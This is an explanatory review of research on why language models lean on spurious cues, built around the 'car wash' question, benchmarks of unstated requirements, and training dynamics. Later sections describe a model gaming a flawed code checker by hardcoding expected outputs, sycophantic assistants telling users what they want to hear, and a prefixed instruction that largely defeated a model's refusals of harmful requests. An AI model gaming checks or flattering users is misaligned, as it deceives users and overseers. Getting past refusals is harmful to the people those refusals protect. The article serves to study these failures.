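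Some correct answers came with reasoning unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. In an initial single try, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten tries, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, put the same choice to 10,000 people. 71.5% said "drive", and the rest chose "walk", the answer that people online were mocking. People did better than 46 of the 53 models, though one of those, GPT-5, was about level with them, with seven right answers out of ten. Wunderlich puts the number at 48, but seven models on his own list beat people. The participants had two buttons and little reason to think hard, so this is a loose baseline.

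### Varying the distance

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can answer this question correctly for the wrong reason. It may say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to favour driving. To find out which, a tester can ask about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considered whether the car was needed should now say "walk", while one that favours driving will still say "drive".

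The researchers began with seven models whose weights are public, so that they could read the probability of each answer. They calculated a score:

*s* = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, walking is about nine times as likely as driving, and at −2.4, driving is about 11 times as likely as walking. The researchers asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which requires a car only if the shop is far away.

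For the coffee shop, the score should start above zero and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. A model that obeyed this requirement would have a flat curve below zero. If the model instead weighs the requirement against the distance, its car wash curve will have the same shape as its coffee curve but sit lower:

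*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) + *δ*

Here *d* is the distance and *δ* is a negative number that represents the effect of the requirement.

The second description fitted all seven models better. Across models, the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1. The table gives each model's average score for the question at 100 metres and the shortest distance at which it favoured driving.

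| Model | Score at 100 m | Favours driving to the car wash from | Favours driving to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | Never, up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

The shift varies more with distance than the averages show. Qwen3-8B's curves are 4.9 apart on average but 8.8 apart at 10 metres. A correlation also ignores steepness, so an almost flat curve can correlate strongly with a steep one. Neither point undermines the main result, because six of the models changed from walking to driving as the car wash got further away, and a flat curve would never cross zero to make that change.

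GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but its curve also sloped. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away (+0.9), so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer. Li and colleagues think it got the right answer for the wrong reason. However, a slope is not always a fault, because a model that allows for a small chance that the user only wants to visit the car wash should become more confident about driving as the distance grows.

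These scores also measure only a model's immediate preference, because the researchers added the word "Final:" after the prompt and read the probabilities of the two answers without letting the model reason first. The results can differ greatly from the advice a user would get. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B preferred to walk 100 kilometres for coffee. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to pass here, but it chose driving once in ten tries in Opper's test.

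Li and colleagues also removed the distance from the question, replaced it with a vague phrase, or changed it to 100 kilometres. Each edit moved all seven models towards driving. Similar edits to the user's goal had smaller effects, in varying directions. The size of these effects depended heavily on the replacement text, so they base their conclusions on the curves.

Two similar questions, about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre, produced the same pattern. The tyre question is weaker evidence because the expected answer is to drive to the tyre shop on the flat tyre, which is used elsewhere in the same study as an example of a mistake.

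The cue did not always decide the answer. In another test, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Price affected the scores of all six models, but five still favoured the suitable business at every price.

### Which requirements models miss

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, an obvious cue such as low cost or a short distance favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. Fourteen models each gave ten free-form answers to every prompt, and Qwen3-32B graded them. Two human graders agreed with its grades on about 90% of a sample of 300 answers.

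| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or time limit matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

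Models averaged 84.2% accuracy across the 142 prompts. The car wash question comes from the group on which they scored lowest, so it exaggerates how often they miss unstated requirements. On that group, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 31.7%, which is further evidence that its success in the distance test is a poor guide to its written answers.

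*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found a similar weakness with 100 short questions in 20 categories. One category covers trips where an object has to come along, such as returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Eight models averaged 40.0% on this category, which tied for the lowest score. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none right, so the other six averaged about 53%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3% on the full benchmark.

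BrainBench has only five questions per category. Tang reports asking each question ten times, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three times, so a model's score in one category would come from 15 answers. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test this, and Opper's poll is a reason to be cautious about that description.

HOB includes 19 scenarios in which the misleading cue comes in three strengths. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. Two problems with the published example weaken this as evidence that the cue causes the errors. In the weak version, the car wash is about two miles away, so a model that ignored the need for the car might still recommend driving. Also, none of the three versions mentions that the user wants to wash a car. If the other scenarios are similar, the trend shows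 that the cue affects the answer, but not that a weaker cue helps models take the requirement into account.

### Removing the requirement

HOB also contains 141 prompts rewritten to remove the requirement, so the easier option is right. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, which suggests that models often choose the more demanding option when they don't need to. But the rewrites often changed much more than the requirement, and they differed in length from the originals by an average of ten words. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, they changed "couch" to "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

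They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better action in each version and that action differed between the two versions. Two other people also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Each of ten models then chose between two labelled actions seven times for each version.

Selectivity is how much more often a model picks an action when the fact that requires it is present than when that fact is absent. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that choose the demanding action when the requirement is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. Then

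selectivity = *p*₁ − *p*₀

balanced accuracy = (*p*₁ + 1 − *p*₀) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action every time the requirement was present (*p*₁ = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it was absent (*p*₀ = 0.18). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. A model that always chose the demanding action would also have a *p*₁ of 1.00, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.50.

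A benchmark that includes only questions with the requirement reports *p*₁. The difference between that score and balanced accuracy is

*p*₁ − balanced accuracy = [*p*₀ − (1 − *p*₁)] / 2

*p*₀ is how often the model acts on a requirement that doesn't exist, and 1 − *p*₁ is how often it misses a real one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the one-sided score is too high by (0.18 − 0) / 2 = 0.09. All ten models made the first error more often than the second, so the one-sided score is too high for all of them, by 0.04 to 0.11.

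| Model | Requirement present | Requirement absent | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
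| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The ranking changes too. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the one-sided score but fourth on balanced accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. A one-sided score can also make a prompt look like a fix when the prompt only makes the model more cautious.

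Whether the inflated score matters to a user depends on the consequences of each error. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, whereas someone who drives there for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. Balanced accuracy counts these errors equally, so a user who cares mainly about getting the job done might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1. But someone who wants to know whether the model takes the requirement into account needs results from both versions of the question.

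Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though the comparison favours the raters. Their ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep, so scenarios they disagreed on were dropped. Raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to choose one action. For three of the nine models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the 95% interval includes the human figure. The gap is much clearer for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout.

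In the 16 scenarios where, as with the car wash, an object has to be at the destination, the models chose the right action 73% of the time when the requirement was present, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds of requirement. When the requirement was absent, they chose the demanding action about as often as in the other groups, so a general preference for one action can't explain why this group is harder.

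Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right action every time on these scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the leading models have not solved the car wash problem, at least for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the similar HOB questions (80.6%), where it answered in its own words. Choosing between two labelled actions may make the requirement easier to spot, or the HOB questions may be harder or less clear.

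The researchers also tested whether the models could use the requirement when it was stated. They added a clause stating it, such as one saying the couch was too heavy to carry, and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause about the couch's grey cover. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. With the requirement stated, every model was right at least 95% of the time. The models could evidently apply the requirement, so most of their errors came from failing to supply it themselves.

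### Impossible tasks with many numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated but include numbers that make them look like arithmetic problems. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at up to 8 kilograms a load. Dividing and rounding up gives 38 trips, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

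A model avoids the trap only if it identifies the problem and doesn't carry out the task. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last at 8.8%.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They generated many candidate questions with AI, tried them on four strong models, and kept those that produced failures. When a model spotted the problem too easily, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. Those four models were also among the 12 tested, so the selection may have lowered their scores more than the others'. The study also has no human results, and some people might do the sum before thinking about the funnel too.

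The scoring is strict as well. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went on to do the task. A reply that warned that a funnel won't hold sand, and then worked out the number of trips with a bucket, might be useful to the worker but could count as a failure. Because every request is impossible, a model that objected to everything with a plausible reason could score well. The benchmark doesn't include possible versions of the requests, such as the same request with a bucket instead of a funnel.

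Models fell into the trap more often when a question contained more numbers, and this held within all four types of trap. Numbers may therefore act as a cue to start calculating. But questions with more numbers can also differ in other ways, such as length, and the researchers didn't add or remove numbers while keeping the rest of a question the same.

Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four of the models had recognised a problem but complied anyway. They removed the original task and its numbers, and asked only whether the impossible action was feasible and why. The models now answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time.

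The researchers think the models have the relevant knowledge but the task suppresses it. The result supports this only for the cases they retested, where the model had already mentioned the problem and so probably knew about it. They didn't retest cases where a model never raised any objection, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek R1's. Some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge.

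The car wash question itself provides more direct evidence that models have the knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it never answered "drive". When instructed to set out the situation and the task first, it answered "drive" 85% of the time, although the instruction gave it no new facts about cars. But the effect is fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of instruction produced the right answer every time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt from a working product.

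### Whether the question is ambiguous or a trick

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people defended the models by arguing that the question gives too little information. For example, the car might already be at the car wash, in which case the user should walk. GPT-5.4 mentioned this possibility when several models discussed the question in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, but it still chose driving for the usual reading.

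*The Car Wash Test* replies with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to mention whatever matters. If the user doesn't say otherwise, a listener can assume that the car is with them and that it runs. But Grice's idea also supports the other side, because people rarely ask a question whose answer is obvious. A listener may assume that walking must be a real option because the user offered it, which may partly explain why 28.5% of people chose it.

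The models' explanations are evidence against ambiguity as the main cause, though they aren't conclusive on their own. Wunderlich reports that the wrong answers included much the same reasons: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. If a model had assumed the car was already at the car wash, its explanation would probably have mentioned that. In one answer that came close, Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, but didn't explain how the car would get there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving in, but still recommended walking.

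CORE-100 provides stronger evidence. At least four of five people agreed on the right action in every scenario, including those where an object has to be at the destination, yet several models often chose the other action. An unclear question could explain errors on the original wording, but not this pattern across 16 scenarios that people understood the same way.

Calling the question a trick is fairer, because the question offers an option that can't work and gives a reason to choose it. That makes it a poor measure of how often models give bad advice. It is still useful for finding out what affects their answers, just as it took unusual tests to show what Hans was responding to.

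### Newer models

The results only partly support Chris Hay of IBM, who suggested that the models that fail are mostly small or have reasoning switched off. In BrainBench's category of questions about objects that have to come along, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. If each score comes from 15 answers, GPT-5.4 got two more right and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer.

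Opper's *I want to wash my car*, online by June 2026, appears to contain the most recent published answers to the original question. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 answered "drive", while GPT-5.5 answered "walk" to save fuel and emissions. Each model answered only once. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at using context to fill in routine gaps, but no results on this question seem to be available for it or for Claude Opus 5.5.

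Correct answers to the original wording are now weaker evidence of reasoning, because models can find the question online or may have seen it in training. In one Opper discussion, a model's argument for driving relied partly on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 called the question a classic of lateral thinking. A fair test of a new model would therefore need a new minimal pair.

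### From behaviour to shortcut learning

A short distance is a good reason to walk to a coffee shop. Distance becomes a spurious cue only when something else decides the answer, as the need to bring the car does here. The shortcut would be a learned rule to recommend walking for short trips, regardless of their purpose.

The experiments support part of this account. Six models gave different answers when only the distance changed, though it should have made no difference, and removing the distance moved all seven towards driving. But the purpose of the trip also affected their answers. The requirement lowered the preference for walking in every model, and most models in CORE-100 usually acted on it. The models seem to combine the two considerations but give distance too much weight, which is a milder fault than following a single cue.

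None of this shows where the models learned this behaviour. Wunderlich writes that they have learned to associate short distances with walking, and Tang attributes this to millions of examples in the training data, but neither examined that data. Preference training could have the same effect if raters liked advice to save fuel or get some exercise, which are reasons the models often gave. Li and colleagues make claims only about the models' behaviour.

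## Tracing reliance on a cue to training and inside the model

The car wash experiments show that models give distance too much weight, but they don't show where in training the models learned this. A model could pick up a cue from its pretraining text, from fine-tuning examples, or from the answers that preference training and reinforcement learning reward. Researchers have to vary the training or look inside the model to tell these sources apart. Few outsiders can do either with a large commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from small or open models.

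### Why training favours simple cues

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For a yes-or-no task, the usual choice is the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). The margin *m* is the log-odds that the model gives the right answer, so it is positive when the model favours that answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an item pulls the weights towards its right answer:

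pull = 1 / (1 + *e*^*m*)

At *m* = 0, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the pull is 0.5. At *m* = 3, it gives the right answer a probability of about 95%, and the pull is about 0.05. Further training on an item that the model already gets right with confidence therefore has almost no effect.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 items, and a cue points to the right answer on 900 of them. At the start, each item has a pull of 0.5, for a total of 500. If the model learns the cue first, its reliance on the cue grows until the pulls of the two groups balance, at a margin of about 2.2 on the 900 matching items and −2.2 on the 100 exceptions. Each matching item then has a pull of 0.1 and each exception 0.9, so each group's pull totals 90. Both groups pull the model toward the real rule, which gives the right answer every time, but their total pull is now 180 instead of 500, so the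 model learns the rule more slowly. If the cue matched all 1,000 items, no exceptions would limit the model's reliance on it. The total pull would fall to 47 at a margin of 3 and keep falling as the margin grew.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It proves, for a simple network and under restrictive assumptions, that a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one even when both identify the class perfectly. In its example with photographs of cats and dogs, the network learned to use light intensity but not whiskers or body shapes, which also distinguish the animals but appeared less consistently. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a smaller example, a two-layer network that sorts points on a plane. The network used both horizontal and vertical position with the original points, but ignored vertical position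 when the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes.

A model can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of learning the real rule from them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) demonstrates this with a linear model whose data included a feature that predicted every label perfectly. The model still relied partly on a shortcut. On new items, it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut held and about 30% where it didn't. Its loss on the training exceptions nevertheless approached zero because it had fitted them using random noise in the data, so training loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

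According to that paper, training with this loss tends towards the rule with the largest margins for a given size of weights. Suppose a cue and a real feature both equal 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A weight of 1 on the real feature alone gives a margin of 1. A weight of 0.5 on each gives the same margin, but their combined length is only √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Training therefore favours using both, even though the real feature would be enough.

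Part of this applies to language models. When a model learns to predict the next token, the pull on the right token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it, which is the same formula extended to many possible answers. But the theory doesn't predict which cues a large model will learn first, or whether it will later replace them. Pretraining text contains many exceptions to any one cue, and a large network can learn several rules at once. Du and colleagues noted in 2022 that the theory covered shallow networks and that large language models still lacked a solid account.

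Partial evidence comes from experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained eight-layer models to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Even in randomly generated problems, the number of times the statement appeared correlated with the right answer (0.43). They reduced this correlation to 0.08 by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers.

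Removing a cue from the training data raised accuracy on a different kind of problem by about 7 points for models that also trained on written reasoning, when the problems were no larger than those in training. It made no clear difference for models that didn't train on written reasoning (−0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8). Removing a cue therefore doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended rule.

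### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Sentences about the same subject often have the same grammatical pattern, so the pattern could become a cue. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern instead of the meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests this.

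They planted the association through fine-tuning, so their main experiment is not direct evidence about pretraining. They used open models from the OLMo-2 family with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 21,606 training examples stated facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. One version of the country pattern was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording vague so that phrases such as "is located in" wouldn't reveal the subject.

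They then tested each fact in its own pattern and in one from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, opposites or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the sentence. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2.

| Model | Pattern | Original words | Synonyms | Opposites | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Own | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
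| 1B | Other subject's | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 7B | Own | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7B | Other subject's | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| 13B | Own | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| 13B | Other subject's | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

The models' accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when sentences kept their original words but switched to another subject's pattern, and the largest model's fell the most. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference within the familiar pattern, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. But the models were right only 13% to 24% of the time with random words, so the grammatical pattern alone was not enough. The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of these results.

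The design is also a problem because the sentences are so vague that only their pattern indicates which fact to supply. Given only that Paris has an established relationship with something, "France" is one of many reasonable endings. The pattern is therefore part of the instruction, and a careful reader who had learned to rely on it would also make mistakes when it changed. The experiment shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning can tie answers to a sentence pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern overrides a meaning the model would otherwise have understood.

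Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models without further training. They replaced words with synonyms in instructions for labelling the sentiment of short texts, and counted a prompt as "in-domain" if the model had answered its original wording correctly. With the synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on in-domain prompts and 48% on the others, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But a model that was sensitive to wording for any reason would do better on prompts close to those it had just got right. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative, because they don't know whether the model was trained on these instructions.

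In a final test, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a reasoning dataset in front. They attribute this to the instruction's grammatical pattern, which came from data without refusals. But a version with synonyms, which had the same pattern, lowered refusals only to 35.7%, so the exact words evidently mattered far more than the grammar.

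### Surnames and confident errors

A cleaner experiment controls how strongly a cue predicts the answer from the start of training. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute at random. At ρ = 0 the surname was uninformative, while at ρ = 0.9 it predicted the attribute at least 90% of the time.

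The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of half these people, then asked the models about birthplaces. Some questions were about people in the training data, and others were about people the researchers made up by changing a middle name. They tested several methods for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false or invented answers. Some methods measure the model's confidence, and one trains a simple classifier on its activations.

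Several methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The models increasingly and confidently gave an invented person the birthplace that matched the surname. The same thing happened when the researchers further trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also taught models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but as ρ rose, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

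The researchers varied only ρ, so this is strong evidence that the frequency of a cue in training can cause confident errors. Whether the surname is a shortcut depends on the question. If 90% of people with a surname come from one city, that city is a good guess for a new person with the same name. The model errs when it presents the guess as a known fact, or gives it in place of a fact it has seen.

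Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why confidence stops working as a warning of errors. In a simplified problem, when a positive cue is present, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so the best prediction is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. When there is no cue, both labels are equally likely and the best prediction is 0. They prove that a class of models that fit every training example and still generalise well will approach 0.98 on new inputs with the cue, so a detector that flags only low-confidence answers will miss their errors on those inputs. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new inputs. The proof covers kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, not ordinary language models.

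The researchers couldn't control the training data of existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention at least one of them. The models were more confident and more consistent when this ratio was higher, even when their answers were wrong.

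When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong society had a higher association score with "computer scientist" than the right one (0.0785 versus 0.0099), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on her profession. But the wrong society also scored higher with Adve's name (0.0006 versus 0.0002), so the example can't separate the influence of her profession from that of her name. The scores also come from Wikipedia, which is only a stand-in for the training data, and nobody changed the association to see whether the answer changed.

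### When common text is easier

Some errors seem to come from what is common in text generally, rather than from a particular word acting as a cue. In the 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy, who had led the work on HANS, and his colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is itself a probable piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely, even though the cipher's rules were the same. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results show a pattern to test for, not the abilities of current systems.

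Sensitivity to how ordinary a message sounds is not always a fault. If a message is smudged or misspelled, a reader should prefer the interpretation that makes sense. But in a cipher without errors, each letter determines its replacement, so how ordinary the message sounds is irrelevant. A model that decodes half the letters and fills in a familiar phrase is using a shortcut that usually works elsewhere. A model that has had less practice with rare words has a gap in ability instead. A tester can distinguish the two by reading the wrong answers. A shortcut should produce messages that are more ordinary than the right ones, while a lack of practice should also produce gibberish.

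### When training rewards the cue

In preference training, a preference model often stands in for human raters. It assigns each answer a score, *r*, and learns from comparisons in which people chose one of two answers. The standard formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The preference model is trained with the same logistic loss as before, so a feature that predicts the preferred answer in most comparisons can leave little gradient for learning the others. The model's input includes the answer as well as the question, so the answer's length, tone and agreement with the user can all be spurious cues.

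Suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.85 to an answer's score and being correct adds 0.5. Raters would then choose an answer that agrees over an otherwise equal one 70% of the time, and a correct answer over an otherwise equal one 62% of the time. If a false answer agrees with the user and a correct one doesn't, the false answer scores 0.35 higher and raters choose it 59% of the time. The raters' preference is slight, but a model that always picks the answer with the higher score will choose the false one every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect without removing it.

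Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also from 2023, provided the main early evidence on agreement with users. All five AI assistants in the study were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth. In existing preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

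Length is easier to isolate because a researcher can reward it directly. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues used a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had achieved over fine-tuned models. Length alone can therefore account for much of a measured gain, which may not be an improvement at all if the judges who measure it also like long answers.

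**Flawed checkers.** Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the raters with a program, but the program can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose it checks a model's code on a few known examples, giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model's genuine attempts pass 30% of the time. In 1% of attempts, the model cheats by writing code that just returns the expected outputs, which always passes. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of cheating by *e* raised to the difference in average reward between cheating and genuine attempts, here *e*^0.7, or about 2. After seven updates, cheating rises from 1% to about 58% of attempts, assuming the genuine attempts don't improve. If half of the cheating attempts failed the check, the difference would be only 0.2, and cheating would rise to about 4% of attempts.

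A behaviour can become more common during reinforcement learning even if the reward doesn't favour it. To show that a flaw in the reward taught a model something, researchers therefore need to compare that model with one trained on a different reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards seem to have made the model use habits it already had, such as reasoning in computer code, more often. They often failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

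In their 2026 study of hints, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a biased reward to create shortcuts for a detector to find, not to compare rewards. Both studies used small open models. When people argue that preference training or reinforcement learning gave a commercial model a particular shortcut, they usually rely on the mechanism and on resemblance to these smaller cases.

### Choices that training examples leave unexplained

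A reward or worked solution can be correct without showing a model why one step is better than another. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* using chains of equations. Two chains start from the same known variable, but only one leads to the variable the model must find. The training solutions always began with a step along the correct chain but never showed how to identify it.

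The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B on 6,400 of these problems. With more training, the models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. But the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed rose at first and then fell, because the models increasingly repeated the same opening step and became confident in it whether or not it was right.

The fall disappeared when solutions worked backwards from the target, which made a blind choice unnecessary. It also disappeared when solutions worked forwards but included a line explaining the choice of chain. After 16 passes through data with this explanation, Qwen-2.5-0.5B solved 93% of problems on the first attempt and practically all of them within 32 attempts. Because the second comparison kept the direction the same, it shows that the loss of variety came from the missing explanation rather than from the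 direction.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference when they continued training with reinforcement learning. Models that had learned from forward solutions lost variety, while those that had learned from backward ones did not. Both groups used the same reinforcement learning method, so the structure of the solutions matters at this stage too.

To find out what determined the first step, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the equations in the prompt without changing any of them. The models' preferred branch often shifted, so the researchers suggested that the models may rely on the order of the equations. The shuffle shows that order affects the choice, but not that order was a spurious cue, which would require order to have correlated with the right branch in training. If it hadn't, the models were using it as an arbitrary way to break a tie.

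They found a similar sensitivity in larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When they forced the written reasoning to begin with a particular word, the choice of word changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by up to 5.8 times. In one example, a model with 8 billion parameters had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. Without a forced first word, it reasoned briefly and answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it checked its work at length and reached the right answer, 146.

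Longer reasoning was not always better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it started with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when it started with "Okay". These opening words seem to select a style of reasoning that the model has already learned. Because the researchers imposed the words, the experiment shows that they caused the effect, but not what makes a model choose one style when nobody intervenes.

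### What a model registers and what it uses

To check whether a network encodes a cue, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations. The probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the cue.

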